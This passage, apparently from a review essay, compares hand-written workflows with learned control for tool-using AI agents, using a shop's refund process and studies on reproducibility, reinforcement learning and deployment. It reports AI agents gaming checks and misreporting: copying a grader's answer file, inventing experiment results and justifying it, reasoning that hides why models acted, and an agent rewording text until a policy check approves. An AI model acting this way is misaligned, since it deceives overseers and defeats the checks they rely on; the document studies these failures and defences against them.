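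Rewriting the standard operating procedure (SOP) mattered more for accuracy than releasing it in steps. In a preliminary test with DeepSeek, adding explicit "MUST" rules, exact tool names and decision thresholds raised the success rate from 60.8% to 82.6%, but also raised the share of correct answers that bypassed the procedure from 0.3% to 5.1%. The clearer instructions apparently made some answers easier to infer without following the procedure.

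### Constraints and the wording of plans

*Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (Dhage, August 2026) tested whether stricter code makes repeated runs more alike. The two tasks were calculating expected losses on 12 loans and classifying 10 clauses of a contract, each with four steps in a fixed order. Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-27B attempted each task 100 times under each of three conditions.

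In the baseline, the model called tools freely. In the constrained version, code fixed the order of the steps, allowed only one tool in each, checked its output and limited retries. The third version also required the model to submit a plan in a set format, and code rejected any plan that didn't match the fixed steps. The table gives the reproducibility rate, the share of runs whose entire record was identical to the most common one for that version.

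| Task and model | Baseline | Constraints | Constraints and plan check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Qwen | 91% | 93% | 98% |
| Contract, Qwen | 79% | 68% | 100% |
| Loans, Gemma | 42% | 55% | 100% |
| Contract, Gemma | 56% | 38% | 100% |

The constraints seemed to make both models less reproducible on the contract task. Dhage traced this to the plans the models wrote before starting. Tool calls, steps and final answers were nearly identical across successful runs, even in the baseline. But one run might plan to "load_document" and another to "Load Document", and a single difference in wording broke an exact match. The lower scores therefore don't mean the agents acted less predictably. Some of the difference may also be chance. A standard two-sided test on 79 and 68 matches out of 100 gives a p-value of about 0.08, although the drop for Gemma is harder to attribute to chance.

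The plan check removed nearly all of this variation. The abstract reports perfect reproducibility in all four cases, but the results give 98% for Qwen on the loan task, where the model failed to make a required tool call in two runs.

Part of the improvement comes from how the harness recorded plans. Once a plan passed the check, the harness replaced the model's wording with a standard version, so accepted plans could no longer differ. The experiment gives good reason to be careful with exact matching, but only weak evidence that the plan check changed what the agents did. The tasks also left the models almost no control decisions, since each step had one permitted tool and there were no branches. The benefit could be quite different for a process with unforeseen cases, such as an order with two payments.

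Runs with the full set of constraints used 15% to 17% fewer tokens than the baseline. Qwen was 14% to 25% faster, but Gemma was 41% to 47% slower, perhaps because it needed more attempts to produce a valid plan.

### Limits that hold on every run

Repeated runs can estimate how often an agent does something, but they can't establish that it never will. If an agent makes no forbidden payments in 100 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a shop that handles 10,000 refunds a month would make 300 forbidden payments a month. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs.

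Code can guarantee adherence to a procedure directly. Dhage's constraints limited each step to one tool, and this limit held even in the conditions where measured reproducibility fell. The server in *One Step at a Time* gave a weaker guarantee. It controlled which instruction the model saw, but it could not force the model to follow that instruction, and it relied on the model to report that it had finished. All four models mostly followed the procedure.

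Like LedgerAgent's gate, *LOGIGEN* (2026), a method for creating training tasks, limits an agent's actions without prescribing a fixed path. It puts the rules inside the database, which rejects any change that breaks a rule and returns an error naming that rule.

Such limits enforce only the rules that someone has coded. In τ-bench, the tools reject a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, but they accept whatever number of paid bags the agent enters, even if the airline's policy entitles the customer to more free bags. An agent can therefore charge the wrong amount while making only approved types of call. Rabanser and colleagues found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common kind of violation on τ-bench.

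### Does reinforcement learning make runs more alike?

These studies mostly test prompted models that were not trained on the procedures being tested, so they provide little evidence about an agent trained end to end on refunds. None of them repeats the same tasks many times with both a trained agent and a hand-written workflow.

In principle, training on outcomes should make agents succeed more consistently without fixing the steps they take. GRPO gives the same reward to every run that ends in the correct state, so the reward doesn't favour either of two orders of steps that work equally well. But because nothing keeps both orders in use, chance differences between small groups of runs can gradually make one dominant.

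*Learning to Use Tools* (2026) sampled 16 answers to each mathematics problem. Reinforcement learning increased the share of problems with 16 correct answers and reduced the share with none. On *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which simulates emotional customers, one agent-training method raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average success rate by 17.5 points and its pass^3, the chance that three runs of a task all succeed, by 14.9 points. The smaller rise in pass^3 doesn't mean that runs became less alike. If the chance of success on every task rose from 20% to 40%, pass^3 would rise only from 0.8% to 6.4%.

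The results of Bjarnason and colleagues allow a rough comparison of variation between runs before and after training on software repair, because DeepSWE is Qwen3-32B with further reinforcement learning. At temperature zero, the standard deviation of the overall score in the two harnesses was 1.2 and 1.8 points for Qwen, and 1.0 and 1.5 for DeepSWE. At the recommended temperatures, DeepSWE's scores varied slightly more than Qwen's. Ten runs are too few to distinguish these values, so training had no clear effect on the spread, although it raised the success rate.

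Training often narrows the paths a controller takes. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) tracked how many different tools a controller used per run during training. Without a reward for variety, the number dropped quickly and stayed low as the controller settled on one dominant sequence. Accuracy also stopped improving early, so the more predictable path was worse in this case.

Training can also almost eliminate a step. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), a model that answered questions about images could call a tool to locate objects. It used the tool in about 20% of runs before ordinary reinforcement learning and in 2% afterwards. Skipping the tool may be efficient for image questions, but if the tool were an identity check, the same kind of training could produce an agent that reliably skips it, unless the reward penalised the omission, as *SENTINEL*'s does.

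The narrowing varies over the course of training and between models. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) tracked entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probabilities over the next token. Entropy fell early in agent training, as the model learned to write valid tool calls, but could later rise sharply. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) found that how much variety remained after reinforcement learning depended on the imitation training before it. Models that had also learned to predict the output of their commands kept more varied opening moves. Regardless of their imitation training, the agents repeated the identical command after about half of their errors before reinforcement learning, and after less than 1% of them afterwards.

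A shop that retrains its agent also faces variation between training runs. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) repeated nearly the same reinforcement learning three times, and the resulting agents' average scores differed by no more than about two points. But agents with similar scores can still behave differently. In *PRIOR* (2026), three versions of a model that used tools differently went through identical reinforcement learning and reached about the same accuracy, yet the versions that made more calls per tool-using run at the start still did so at the end. A retrained refund agent could likewise pass the same tests as its predecessor while looking up orders or asking for confirmation at different points, whereas the order of steps in a hard-coded workflow changes only when someone edits the code.

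Developers can reward consistency directly, but doing so can reduce performance. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) trained models to behave more alike across runs. On τ²-bench, the variation in a 3-billion-parameter model's progress, relative to its average, fell by 26%. For a 7-billion-parameter model, absolute variation also fell, but average progress fell by more, so the model had become more consistent partly by failing more regularly.

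## Studies of how far learned control can be read and checked

Before running its refund system, a shop may want to know which paths the system can take and which actions it can never take. During a run, an employee may need to see how far a case has progressed. After a complaint, someone has to find out what the system did and why.

### Proving something about every run

The refund state machine has eight transitions:

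```
LOOK_UP  → CHECK       order found
LOOK_UP  → ESCALATE    order not found
CHECK    → REFUND      verdict is "allowed"
CHECK    → ESCALATE    any other verdict
REFUND   → DONE        payment succeeded
REFUND   → REFUND      first attempt failed
REFUND   → ESCALATE    second attempt failed
ESCALATE → DONE        always
```

Only the REFUND state issues payments, and the only arrows into it come from CHECK and from REFUND itself. Every run starts in LOOK_UP, so it must pass through CHECK before it first reaches REFUND. No run can therefore issue a refund before a policy check. A program can test the same property on a much larger graph by deleting CHECK and searching for a remaining route from the start to REFUND.

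The proof covers every possible order, including kinds nobody has thought of. It doesn't show that the verdict is correct. It doesn't even show that the shop refunds the amount it checked, because the code never compares the two amounts.

This graph has only five possible paths, so a reviewer can read them all. During a run, the state and the retry counter show exactly where a case is in the graph. Afterwards, the reviewer can explain each step from the log and the code. If a case went to an employee because the verdict wasn't "allowed", the reviewer can see from the code that an "allowed" verdict would have led to a payment attempt.

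With four tools and up to 20 steps, the model loop allows about 1.5 trillion sequences of tool names, before counting different arguments. Training makes most of them very unlikely but rules out none. An employee can see the calls made so far, but no variable determines the next one. Afterwards, the employee can learn from the code only that the model picked each step.

### Where fixed workflows become hard to read

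A fixed workflow is less transparent when a model works inside its steps. In *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification*, a program sends each product description through six stages to find its customs code. The system extracts the product's attributes, retrieves about 40 candidate headings, cuts them to ten, and then to three after reading the relevant legal notes. It then chooses a subheading and gives a final score with citations. Each stage leaves a record, so a customs officer can see which stage eliminated the correct heading, but the record doesn't show what produced the model's rankings.

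The citations help only if they support the answer, and a predicted code can be correct even when the cited rule doesn't justify it. The workflow gave the same six-digit code as the benchmark for 64.2% of 632 products, and the researchers reviewed the 226 disagreements by hand. That review could reveal errors in the benchmark, but not codes that matched the benchmark without being justified by the cited rule.

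Large sets of rules are hard to read even when no model is involved. The tariff has 99 chapters, and the notes in them often move a product to a different chapter. For instance, a thin filament made of the plastic PLA is classified as a plastic filament rather than as PLA, because the notes give form priority over material. In software, 30 independent yes-or-no branches produce about a billion paths. No one could read them all, but a program could still check whether any path reaches a refund without a policy check.

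### What a log leaves out

Suppose a trained agent correctly refunds $25 to the gift card used in the order with two payments. The log shows the lookup, the policy check and the refund. The agent may have applied the gift-card rule in its instructions, picked whichever payment came first in the database record, or repeated a pattern from training cases in which small refunds always went to gift cards. All three would produce the same log here but could lead to different refunds on the next order.

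The shop could investigate by changing one feature of the case at a time and rerunning it, for example with the order of the payments reversed. Because runs vary, it would need to run each version many times, and it would test only the causes someone had thought of.

The reasoning that many models write before they act may not accurately explain their actions, even though it seems easier to interpret. The same policy writes the reasoning and chooses the action, and if training rewards only the result, nothing requires the reasoning to show what determined the choice.

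### How faithfully models report their reasons

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether models disclose that they are tailoring an answer to the user. They gave 15 models questions on which people disagree, such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees, along with evidence of the user's views. The evidence appeared in identical wording either in the user's message or in a tool result. A single judging model read the reasoning in one call and the answer in another.

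Their main measure is the share of cases in which the answer matches the preference but the reasoning doesn't mention a decision to follow it:

unreported following = *F* × (1 − *V*)

*F* is the share of answers that match the preference, and *V* is the share of those whose reasoning reports the decision. If half of the answers match and 60% of those report the decision, then 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, of all answers match the preference without reporting the decision.

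Every model reported the decision less often when the evidence came from a tool. The gap in *V* ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B, and unreported following was 3 to 21 points higher. This matters for agents because they get much of their information from tools.

Some of the gap may come from coincidental matches between a model's answer and the evidence. Each question had two sides, and Gema and colleagues tested evidence for both, so a model that ignored the evidence and always took the same side would match it half the time. Across all the models, *F* was between 43% and 58%. If evidence from tools influenced the models less, more of the matches would be coincidences, in which the model had no decision to report. Gema and colleagues excluded cases in which the model took a firm position without the evidence, but this doesn't rule out all coincidences. They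 also wrote the tool call, so the experiment tests how models use a tool's result, not how they choose a tool.

When the models were asked to explain how each source affected their answer, the gap in how often they followed a source without reporting it narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about evidence in the user's message.

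Gema and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, look for tailored answers in the transcripts. They measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen tailored case a higher score than a randomly chosen other case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The AUROC was 0.71 to 0.73 when the transcripts included the reasoning. Including the reasoning raised the AUROC by 0.01 to 0.02 when the evidence was in the user's message and made no detectable difference when the evidence came from a tool.

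In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how two small reasoning models choose whether to call a tool. They trained a simple classifier on the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Before a model had written any reasoning, the classifier could predict whether the model would call a tool, with an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on each of two benchmarks.

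The classifier may partly be recognising requests that make the choice obvious, such as those where no tools are available, so this result alone doesn't show that the reasoning has no effect on the decision. Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore also changed the activations, adding or subtracting a multiple of the average difference between cases with and without a tool call. At the strongest setting, this turned 21% to 79% of the cases without a tool call into tool calls, depending on the model and benchmark. It removed the call in 11% to 58% of the cases that had one. A change of similar size taken from an unrelated task had no effect on the decision.

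The written reasoning often changed to fit the new choice. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only tool set the volume. The unaltered model replied that it couldn't play music, while the altered one produced reasoning that led it to set the volume to 100. For Qwen3-4B on one benchmark, two judging models gave the same classification to 58 of the 62 tool calls that the change had produced. In 53 of these, the reasoning contained invented facts, default values or intentions to support the call.

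The intervention continued while the model wrote its reasoning, so the experiment doesn't isolate a decision made before the reasoning began. But because the researchers knew what caused the action, the experiment does show that a model can give fluent reasons for an action without mentioning its cause.

Measurements of faithfulness also depend on the method. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), agents carried out the decisions they stated but drew wrong conclusions from their own reasoning. The measured rate of mismatch between statement and action was about ten times higher with one method of extracting the decision from the text than with another. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), concludes that reasoning models are more faithful than the models they are built on, but still far from perfect.

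### A shortcut learned from the final answer

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set up training so that an agent could learn a bad reason for calling a tool. They trained it with GRPO on 500 factual questions, which benefit from a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from running Python. In each experiment, they added the same irrelevant text, such as a label resembling a web index entry, to every factual question. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

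They then added the same text to mathematics problems. The table shows how often the agents searched the web on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that wasn't in the training data.

| Added text | Trained with it, tested without it | Trained with it, tested with it | Trained without it, tested with it | Trained with it and a penalty, tested with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 0.9% | 40.1% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
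| "Reference" label | 1.2% | 21.3% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| Instruction to put the answer in tags | 0.0% | 9.5% | 1.9% | 0.3% |

The reward explains how this happened. A run that searched and answered a factual question correctly got a positive advantage, so training made searching more likely after similar prompts. Those prompts all contained both a factual question and the label, and the reward did not indicate which of them made the search useful. The label never appeared on a mathematics problem during training, so the agent had no chance to learn that it was irrelevant. Even if the label had appeared on one, a needless search would not have lowered the reward as long as the answer was right.

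A test of final answers could easily miss this, since accuracy was 83.0% with the web-index label and 84.4% without it. The instruction about tags was easier to catch because accuracy there fell from 93.4% to 81.6%. The shop could have the same problem if its simulator wrote "urgent" only in requests that deserved a refund.

Yang and colleagues removed the shortcut by having another model judge whether each tool call was necessary and subtracting 0.5 for each one that wasn't. A correct answer with one needless search then earned 0.5 instead of 1.

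Yang and colleagues' training data made the association perfect, which is rare in real data. Placing programming-related labels on the mathematics problems also had little effect on how often the agent ran Python for factual questions. The agent improved at factual questions during training but barely at mathematics, so Yang and colleagues suggest that shortcuts form only for tools the agent has learned to use well. The study used only two kinds of task, so other differences between them could also explain the result.

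A reward based on tool calls can fail more visibly. In the chemistry experiment by Dariani and colleagues, when extra calls carried no penalty, 97% of runs ended with the agent having used all its allowed calls without answering. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) calls reward exploitation by search agents "tool-call hacking".

Thaman (2026) measured exploitation in finished models with the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, whose tasks can be solved honestly but contain shortcuts. In one task, an agent has to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls without the shortcut. OpenAI's o3 used only two tool calls because it found a file of answers meant for the grader and copied them.

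Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model. DeepSeek-V3, which was trained from the same base model mainly by imitation, had a rate of 0.6%. The two models differ in all of their training after the base model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

In 72% of the exploits, the model's reasoning included an explicit rationale, which often presented the shortcut as ordinary problem-solving. R1-Zero, for example, invented the results of a machine-learning experiment and then described this as prioritising a valid submission under time pressure. A reader of the reasoning could catch many such cases, but only by recognising that the justification was bad.

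Removing opportunities to cheat worked better than asking agents to use valid methods, although the evidence comes from different tests. Thaman's restrictions, such as hiding the grader's files, cut exploits by 88% without lowering task success. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, judges found reward hacking in 57.1% of runs by seven leading agents. Prompts that stressed valid methods lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted solutions they had recognised as invalid.

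### Learning that produces code

Learned control can be stored as code instead of in a model's parameters. In *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026) used a model to write and improve workflows in ordinary Python. The workflows call normal tools and "pseudo-tools", which are model calls that receive only the information needed for one subtask.

The first comparison was between hand-written workflows and a model that chose its own steps, with both using the same tools. The workflows scored higher on 12 of 19 tasks and averaged 64%, compared with the model's 56%, at less than half the cost. The model scored slightly higher on τ-bench's retail tasks, 56% against 52%, although it had no training on these tasks and its prompt did not include the procedure built into the workflow.

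In the learning experiments, a stronger model received the workflow's code, a summary of how each part performed, examples of failures and a history of earlier attempts. It then returned an edited version of the code. The system kept the edit if training accuracy rose, or if training accuracy stayed the same and accuracy on a separate evaluation set rose. Otherwise, it restored the old code. Kumar and colleagues report results on eight tasks. The middle column below averages the results for the five that apparently couldn't be solved without calling a model.

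| Control | All eight tasks | Five tasks that needed a model | Cost per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written workflow | 55% | 64% | $0.49 |
| Model chooses each step, hand-made tools | 44% | 52% | $1.15 |
| Learned workflow, starting from the hand-written one | 62% | 66% | $0.55 |
| Learned workflow, starting from hand-made tools only | 69% | 70% | $0.37 |
| Learned workflow and learned pseudo-tools | 76% | 67% | $0.73 |

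On three tasks, the learning methods found programs that bypassed the supplied tools and solved the problems with text matching and search. These programs account for much of the improvement, including a rise from 21% to 100% on trip planning. On the other five tasks, the best learned workflow beat the hand-written one by about six points. The learned workflows' scores are also somewhat flattering because they come from whichever round did best on the evaluation cases.

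Learning improved accuracy while keeping the control readable by people. For every round, the system saves the old code, the new code, a list of the differences and the reason given for the edit. As with any model explanation, the stated reason may not be why the model made the edit, but the list of differences is complete. If an edit moved the policy check to after the refund, a reviewer could see the change before anyone used the new version.

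Code can still be hard to read. Some of the programs that bypassed the tools were hundreds of steps long. Kumar and colleagues call bypassing the tools a form of reward hacking, although most of the programs also worked on new cases. They acknowledge that it can make the workflow less interpretable, which defeats the purpose of using code, and they leave auditing learned workflows to later research. Limiting program length or requiring the workflow to use the supplied tools might keep the code readable but make it somewhat less accurate.

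### Routing values and logic rules

Koenigstein (2026) takes another approach in *AgensFlow*, where the learned policy is a table. The system sorts each situation by features such as the type of task, the parts already completed and the estimated quality of the evidence. For each situation and action, the table records the number of attempts, the average reward and the failure rate. The router picks the permitted action with the highest score:

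score = average reward + *c* √( log(*N* + 1) / *n* ) − 0.5 × failure rate

*N* is the number of visits to the situation, and *n* is the number of times the router tried this action there. The middle term favours actions with few attempts, and *c* shrinks with experience.

Suppose a router has tried each of two actions 25 times in the same situation. The first has an average reward of 0.70 and never fails, while the second has an average of 0.72 but fails 10% of the time. Both get a bonus of about 0.28, and the second loses about 0.05 for its failures. The router picks the first because it scores 0.98 and the second scores 0.95. This calculation actually causes the choice, unlike a model's written reasoning.

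The router's table of learned values doesn't explain why one action earned more than another, and the rewards come partly from a judging model. Starting the router with values learned on other tasks seemed to raise quality by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1 when one judge scored it, but by only 0.012 when three did. The table can also become large. After the first 60 tasks, it had 443 nodes, each with several possible actions.

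On 60 synthetic security questions, three judges gave the learned router an average of 0.817 and a fixed pipeline 0.749. The router used 15% more tokens. Its advantage was largest on questions that combined documents from several vendors, and it did slightly worse than the pipeline on simple procedures. But the router had gone through the same 60 questions up to eight times, so the result doesn't show how well it would handle new ones.

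*VADAOrchestra*, by Baldazzi, Bellomarini and colleagues (2026), records a model's choices as logic rules. The model, which hasn't been trained for this task, chooses tools as results arrive. If a chosen tool depends on others, code adds them and enforces the order. The model can also write new rules for combining results, and a logic engine executes those rules.

In the paper's example, a bank may not have more than 25% of its capital at risk with one borrower. Two companies are each within the limit, at 16.375% and 14.375%. The model detects that their profiles are similar and looks up who controls them. Both belong to the same fund, so the model writes a rule that adds the two amounts, and the total of 30.75% exceeds the limit. An analyst can check every lookup and calculation, and can rerun the rules on the same data without the model and get the same result.

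The rules don't record why the model flagged a possible connection. If it hadn't, it would have produced an equally valid set of rules showing two loans within the limit, with no sign that anything was missing. Replay also suits analysis better than refunds, because rerunning a refund's rules would pay the customer twice unless the shop used a copy of its database.

With GPT-4o, *VADAOrchestra* gave exactly the right answer to 65% of questions about a financial database, compared with 63% for an ordinary agent that used the same reasoning tools. With the weaker Llama-3.3-70B, it scored 50% and the ordinary agent 58%, mainly because Llama wrote faulty rules. The more readable design was therefore less accurate only with the weaker model, though Baldazzi and colleagues report that it also takes longer to run.

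### A bound on actions

The shop can recover the state machine's guarantee without understanding its trained model. It can put a small program between the model and the payment system:

```
approved ← empty list
for each call the model proposes:
    if check_policy(order, method, amount):
        run the check
        if verdict = "allowed":  add (order, method, amount) to approved
    if issue_refund(order, method, amount):
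        if (order, method, amount) is in approved:
            remove it from approved, then pay
        else:
            refuse and tell the model why
    if any other tool:  run it
```

Every payment now follows a successful check of the same order, payment method and amount. The proof relies only on these few lines, not on the model, so it still holds if the shop retrains the agent, or if the agent has learned a shortcut or gives false reasons. The lines also fix the state machine's failure to compare the amount checked with the amount paid.

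The guarantee holds only if the program controls the only route to the payment system and the model can't edit the approved list. AgensFlow excludes some actions before the router chooses, but it also has a component that monitors the record of a run and stops the run after a violation, which would be too late for a refund that the shop can't reverse. AgensFlow's router also tries every permitted action at least once in each situation it learns about, so the shop has to exclude in advance any action it never wants taken.

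Such a program limits what the agent can do but doesn't explain the agent's choices or make them good. An agent that never refunds anyone would satisfy it. An agent could also send $25 to the credit card if the policy check wrongly approved that method.

Training can teach an agent to get around the check. If `check_policy` uses a model to judge a description written by the agent, and the reward depends on completed refunds, the agent could learn to reword the description until the check returns "allowed". Every payment would still follow a successful check. The shop can prevent this by having code pass the customer's original message to the check instead.

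## Evidence from deployed systems and practitioner surveys

Companies had to choose between hand-written and learned control long before language models could call tools. From the late 1990s, researchers used reinforcement learning to train the part of a spoken dialogue system that decides what to say or do next, for example when a caller reports a broken phone line. Commercial telephone systems mostly kept their hand-drawn call flows, which are state machines much like the shop's refund workflow. *Where Do We Go from Here?* (Pieraccini and Huerta, 2008) describes research and commercial systems as evolving in parallel because they had different goals.

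### Telephone systems before language models

*Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Paek, 2006) explains why developers resisted learned policies. If a customer complains that the system asked for an account number twice, a developer using a call flow can find the branch responsible and change it. With a learned policy, the developer has to adjust the reward or the description of the situation and train again, which may change the system's behaviour elsewhere. Developers also had to set the reward by intuition, and small changes to it could have large effects.

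Paek also doubted the research evidence. Researchers often tested a policy on the same simulated caller they had used to train it, which Paek considered close to cheating. They also compared learned policies with hand-written rules that nobody had tuned for the same reward. Paek worked at Microsoft Research and presented these views as opinions, not as findings from a survey of developers.

Commercial developers also followed a rule called VUI-completeness (VUI stands for voice user interface), which requires them to specify what the system does in every possible situation. *Enhanced Monitoring Tools and Online Dialogue Optimisation* (Putois, Laroche and Bretier, 2010) quotes the rule as "No unpredictable user input should ever lead to unforeseeable behaviour." A call flow can meet this standard if it has a fallback for anything it doesn't recognise. *Automating spoken dialogue management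 design using machine learning* (Paek and Pieraccini) examined how learning could still be useful to commercial developers. Vaht's seminar slides on that paper summarise one compromise, in which developers control the overall flow and leave smaller choices to learning.

Putois and colleagues built a system at the French telecoms company Orange that scheduled repair appointments by phone. Developers wrote every branch. At some points they wrote several alternatives, such as offering the caller a time or asking for one, and a learning program chose among them. The program received a reward of 30 for an appointment and 10 for a transfer to a human operator, minus 1 each time the system failed to hear or understand the caller.

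The system completed 51% of calls when it chose at random and 70% after learning, but random choice is a weak baseline. The program learned to offer times and to speak impersonally, and its separate copies on different servers all reached the same solution. A developer could have found these preferences by testing each alternative and then written them into the call flow. Putois and colleagues present it as an advantage that developers can understand and reuse what the program learned. They were describing their employer's own design tool, and they don't report how the learned policy compared with the best fixed version.

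Orange's *From research to industry* says that developers continued to favour simple systems that were easy to read and maintain, even though reinforcement learning had halved the number of failed dialogues. If that is right, the simple systems were more common but less successful than those that used reinforcement learning.

A later comparison suggests the opposite. Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?*, tested 16 dialogue systems on 1,000 tasks such as finding a restaurant and booking a train. In a pipeline, separate modules interpret the user's words, track what the user wants, choose an action and write the reply. "End-to-end" here means that a single network produces the reply directly from the conversation, not that the system is trained on the outcome of the whole task. The middle column below gives results for 100 tasks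 that each combined three subjects, such as a restaurant, a train and a tourist attraction.

| System | All tasks, simulated users | Three subjects, simulated users | Human users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, hand-written policy | 80.9% | 69% | 62% |
| Same pipeline, policy trained by reinforcement learning | 54.1% | 21% | Not tested |
| Hand-written policy, learned tracking of the user's wishes (SUMBT) | 27.8% | 0% | 27% |
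| Learned module that chooses the action and writes the reply (LaRL) | 47.7% | 0% | 23% |
| End-to-end network (DAMD) | 48.5% | 12% | 23% |
| End-to-end network (TSCP) | 11.8% | 1% | Not tested |

The first two rows are the most useful comparison because only the policy changed, and the hand-written policy scored 27 points higher. But the simulated user also followed hand-written rules, which may have suited a hand-written policy. The test with people avoids this problem but doesn't isolate the policy. With a different module for tracking the user's wishes, a pipeline with hand-written control succeeded with only 27% of people, little better than the end-to-end network. Much of the best pipeline's lead therefore probably came from understanding users correctly. Takanobu and colleagues, who helped build the test platform, attribute the lead to the detailed labels used to train the pipeline's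 modules.

These networks are also much weaker than current language models, so their scores are a poor guide to how a trained agent would perform now. The developers' reasons for wanting control are less dated, and they reappear in accounts of recent agents.

### Short runs and fixed stages

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied language model agents in use between April and November 2025. They interviewed 20 teams, 14 with systems in production and six with pilots that served real users. They also received 306 survey responses from people who build agents and focused on the 86 that described systems in production or pilot use. Every survey question was optional, so some results rest on far fewer answers.

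Sixteen of the 20 teams used structured workflows. One system, for example, helps medical staff get approval from insurers. Its code requires the agent to look up the patient's coverage, review whether the treatment is medically necessary and then identify risks, but the agent decides how to complete each stage. Only one team let its agent explore without such a structure, and it did so in an isolated environment with automated checks on the results.

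In the survey, 68% of 60 respondents said that their agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Pan and colleagues treat this as further evidence of static workflows, but it is better evidence of close human supervision, because the number of steps doesn't show whether the model or hard-coded logic chose them. An agent that freely picks eight tool calls and then asks an employee for approval would count the same as a script with eight stages.

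Fourteen of the 20 teams used models without further training, five used imitation training at least sometimes, and one, working on scientific discovery, used a model trained by reinforcement learning. Teams said training took a lot of work and they would have to repeat it whenever the underlying model changed. A new model could also break their prompts and surrounding code, so some teams kept old models running. Moonshot AI cited the same problem as an argument against workflows.

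The low number for reinforcement learning also understates how much learned control these companies used. Ten teams reported choosing Claude or OpenAI models, including o3, which had already been trained to use tools.

Pan and colleagues found these systems through professional networks and public events, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. Some of the researchers worked at IBM and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and the project received gifts from companies that sell AI services, including Amazon, Google and IBM. The researchers warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The interviews are more useful for explaining why teams chose their designs.

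### Why common use is weak evidence of performance

The study doesn't compare the success rates of fixed workflows and model-chosen control. Most teams couldn't have supplied such a comparison, because 15 of the 20 had no benchmark. Among surveyed developers who had compared their agent with ordinary software or human work, 83% preferred the agent. But companies that preferred the alternative would often have abandoned the agent, so a survey of deployed systems would miss them.

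The number of deployed systems of each design also depends on how many companies try it. Suppose 100 companies try a fixed workflow and 30 of the workflows reach production, while 20 companies try a trained agent and 10 of the agents reach production. Workflows would make up three quarters of the deployed systems, even though trained agents reached production at a higher rate (50% against 30%).

Companies also choose designs for reasons other than success rate. A shop might keep using a state machine for refunds because an employee can repair it in an afternoon, or because an auditor can read it, even if a trained agent would handle a few more refunds correctly. These are good reasons to use a workflow, but they aren't evidence that the workflow makes better decisions.

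### A script and an agent on one medical portal

In *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026) compared two systems they had built to download mammogram and breast ultrasound reports from a laboratory's website. One was a script that followed programmed steps in a web browser, and the other was an agent that used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to decide where to click and what to type. Both processed the same 69 patients twice, a week apart, although four turned out not to be registered with the laboratory.

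| Measure | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions to download or skip a document | 98.90% | 96.49% |
| Authorised reports missed, both rounds | 0 of 142 | 5 of 142 |
| Unwanted downloads, both rounds | 5 | 11 |
| Time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

The agent took about 13 times as long and cost about 6.2 times as much per report. Schulz and colleagues nevertheless call the two equally reliable, because both had 100% success rates in logging in, finding registered patients and downloading all of a patient's reports. The last figure can't be right for both rounds, since the agent missed five of the 71 authorised reports in the first round. It found all 71 in the second, so its results were also less consistent.

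The agent was a hybrid, in which hand-written code selected reports by date and keyword, checked for duplicates and saved the files. This probably helped the agent's accuracy, and it left the agent few decisions where flexibility would be useful. The website's layout also didn't change during the study, so the experiment didn't test the main reason for using an agent, that it might cope with a new layout when the script fails.

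The cost per report includes computing and model fees but not programmers' time. If the website changed and a programmer spent two hours at $50 an hour repairing the script, the $100 repair would cancel the script's savings on about 640 reports, nine times the number in the study. A small clinic could therefore reasonably care more about repairs than about the fee for each run. A laboratory that retrieved thousands of reports a week would recover the cost quickly.

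Using a case from the health-records platform ClickPalm, the researchers compared two systems they had built themselves. They used one website, one model and two rounds. The result is good evidence for scripting a stable, repetitive task, but a stronger model or a changing website could reduce the script's advantage.

### Turning agent runs into code

A company can also use an agent to discover a procedure and then repeat the procedure without the agent. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes such a system at Microsoft Azure Networking, where agents handle tens of thousands of cloud network incidents a month. A new kind of incident first goes to an agent that investigates freely but needs human approval before it changes anything. If the agent resolves the incident, a program extracts the tool calls, branches and inputs from the log and turns them into a template.

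The template can then move through two promotions:

- It becomes a hybrid workflow after at least ten successful runs, at least 90% of them with the same sequence of actions. There must also be no safety violations and no recent human overrides. Code now fixes the steps, and the model only interprets or classifies information within them.
- It becomes a fully deterministic workflow after at least 50 successful hybrid runs in which the model's classifications were at least 99% consistent. It must pass its tests without the model, and a person must review the code.

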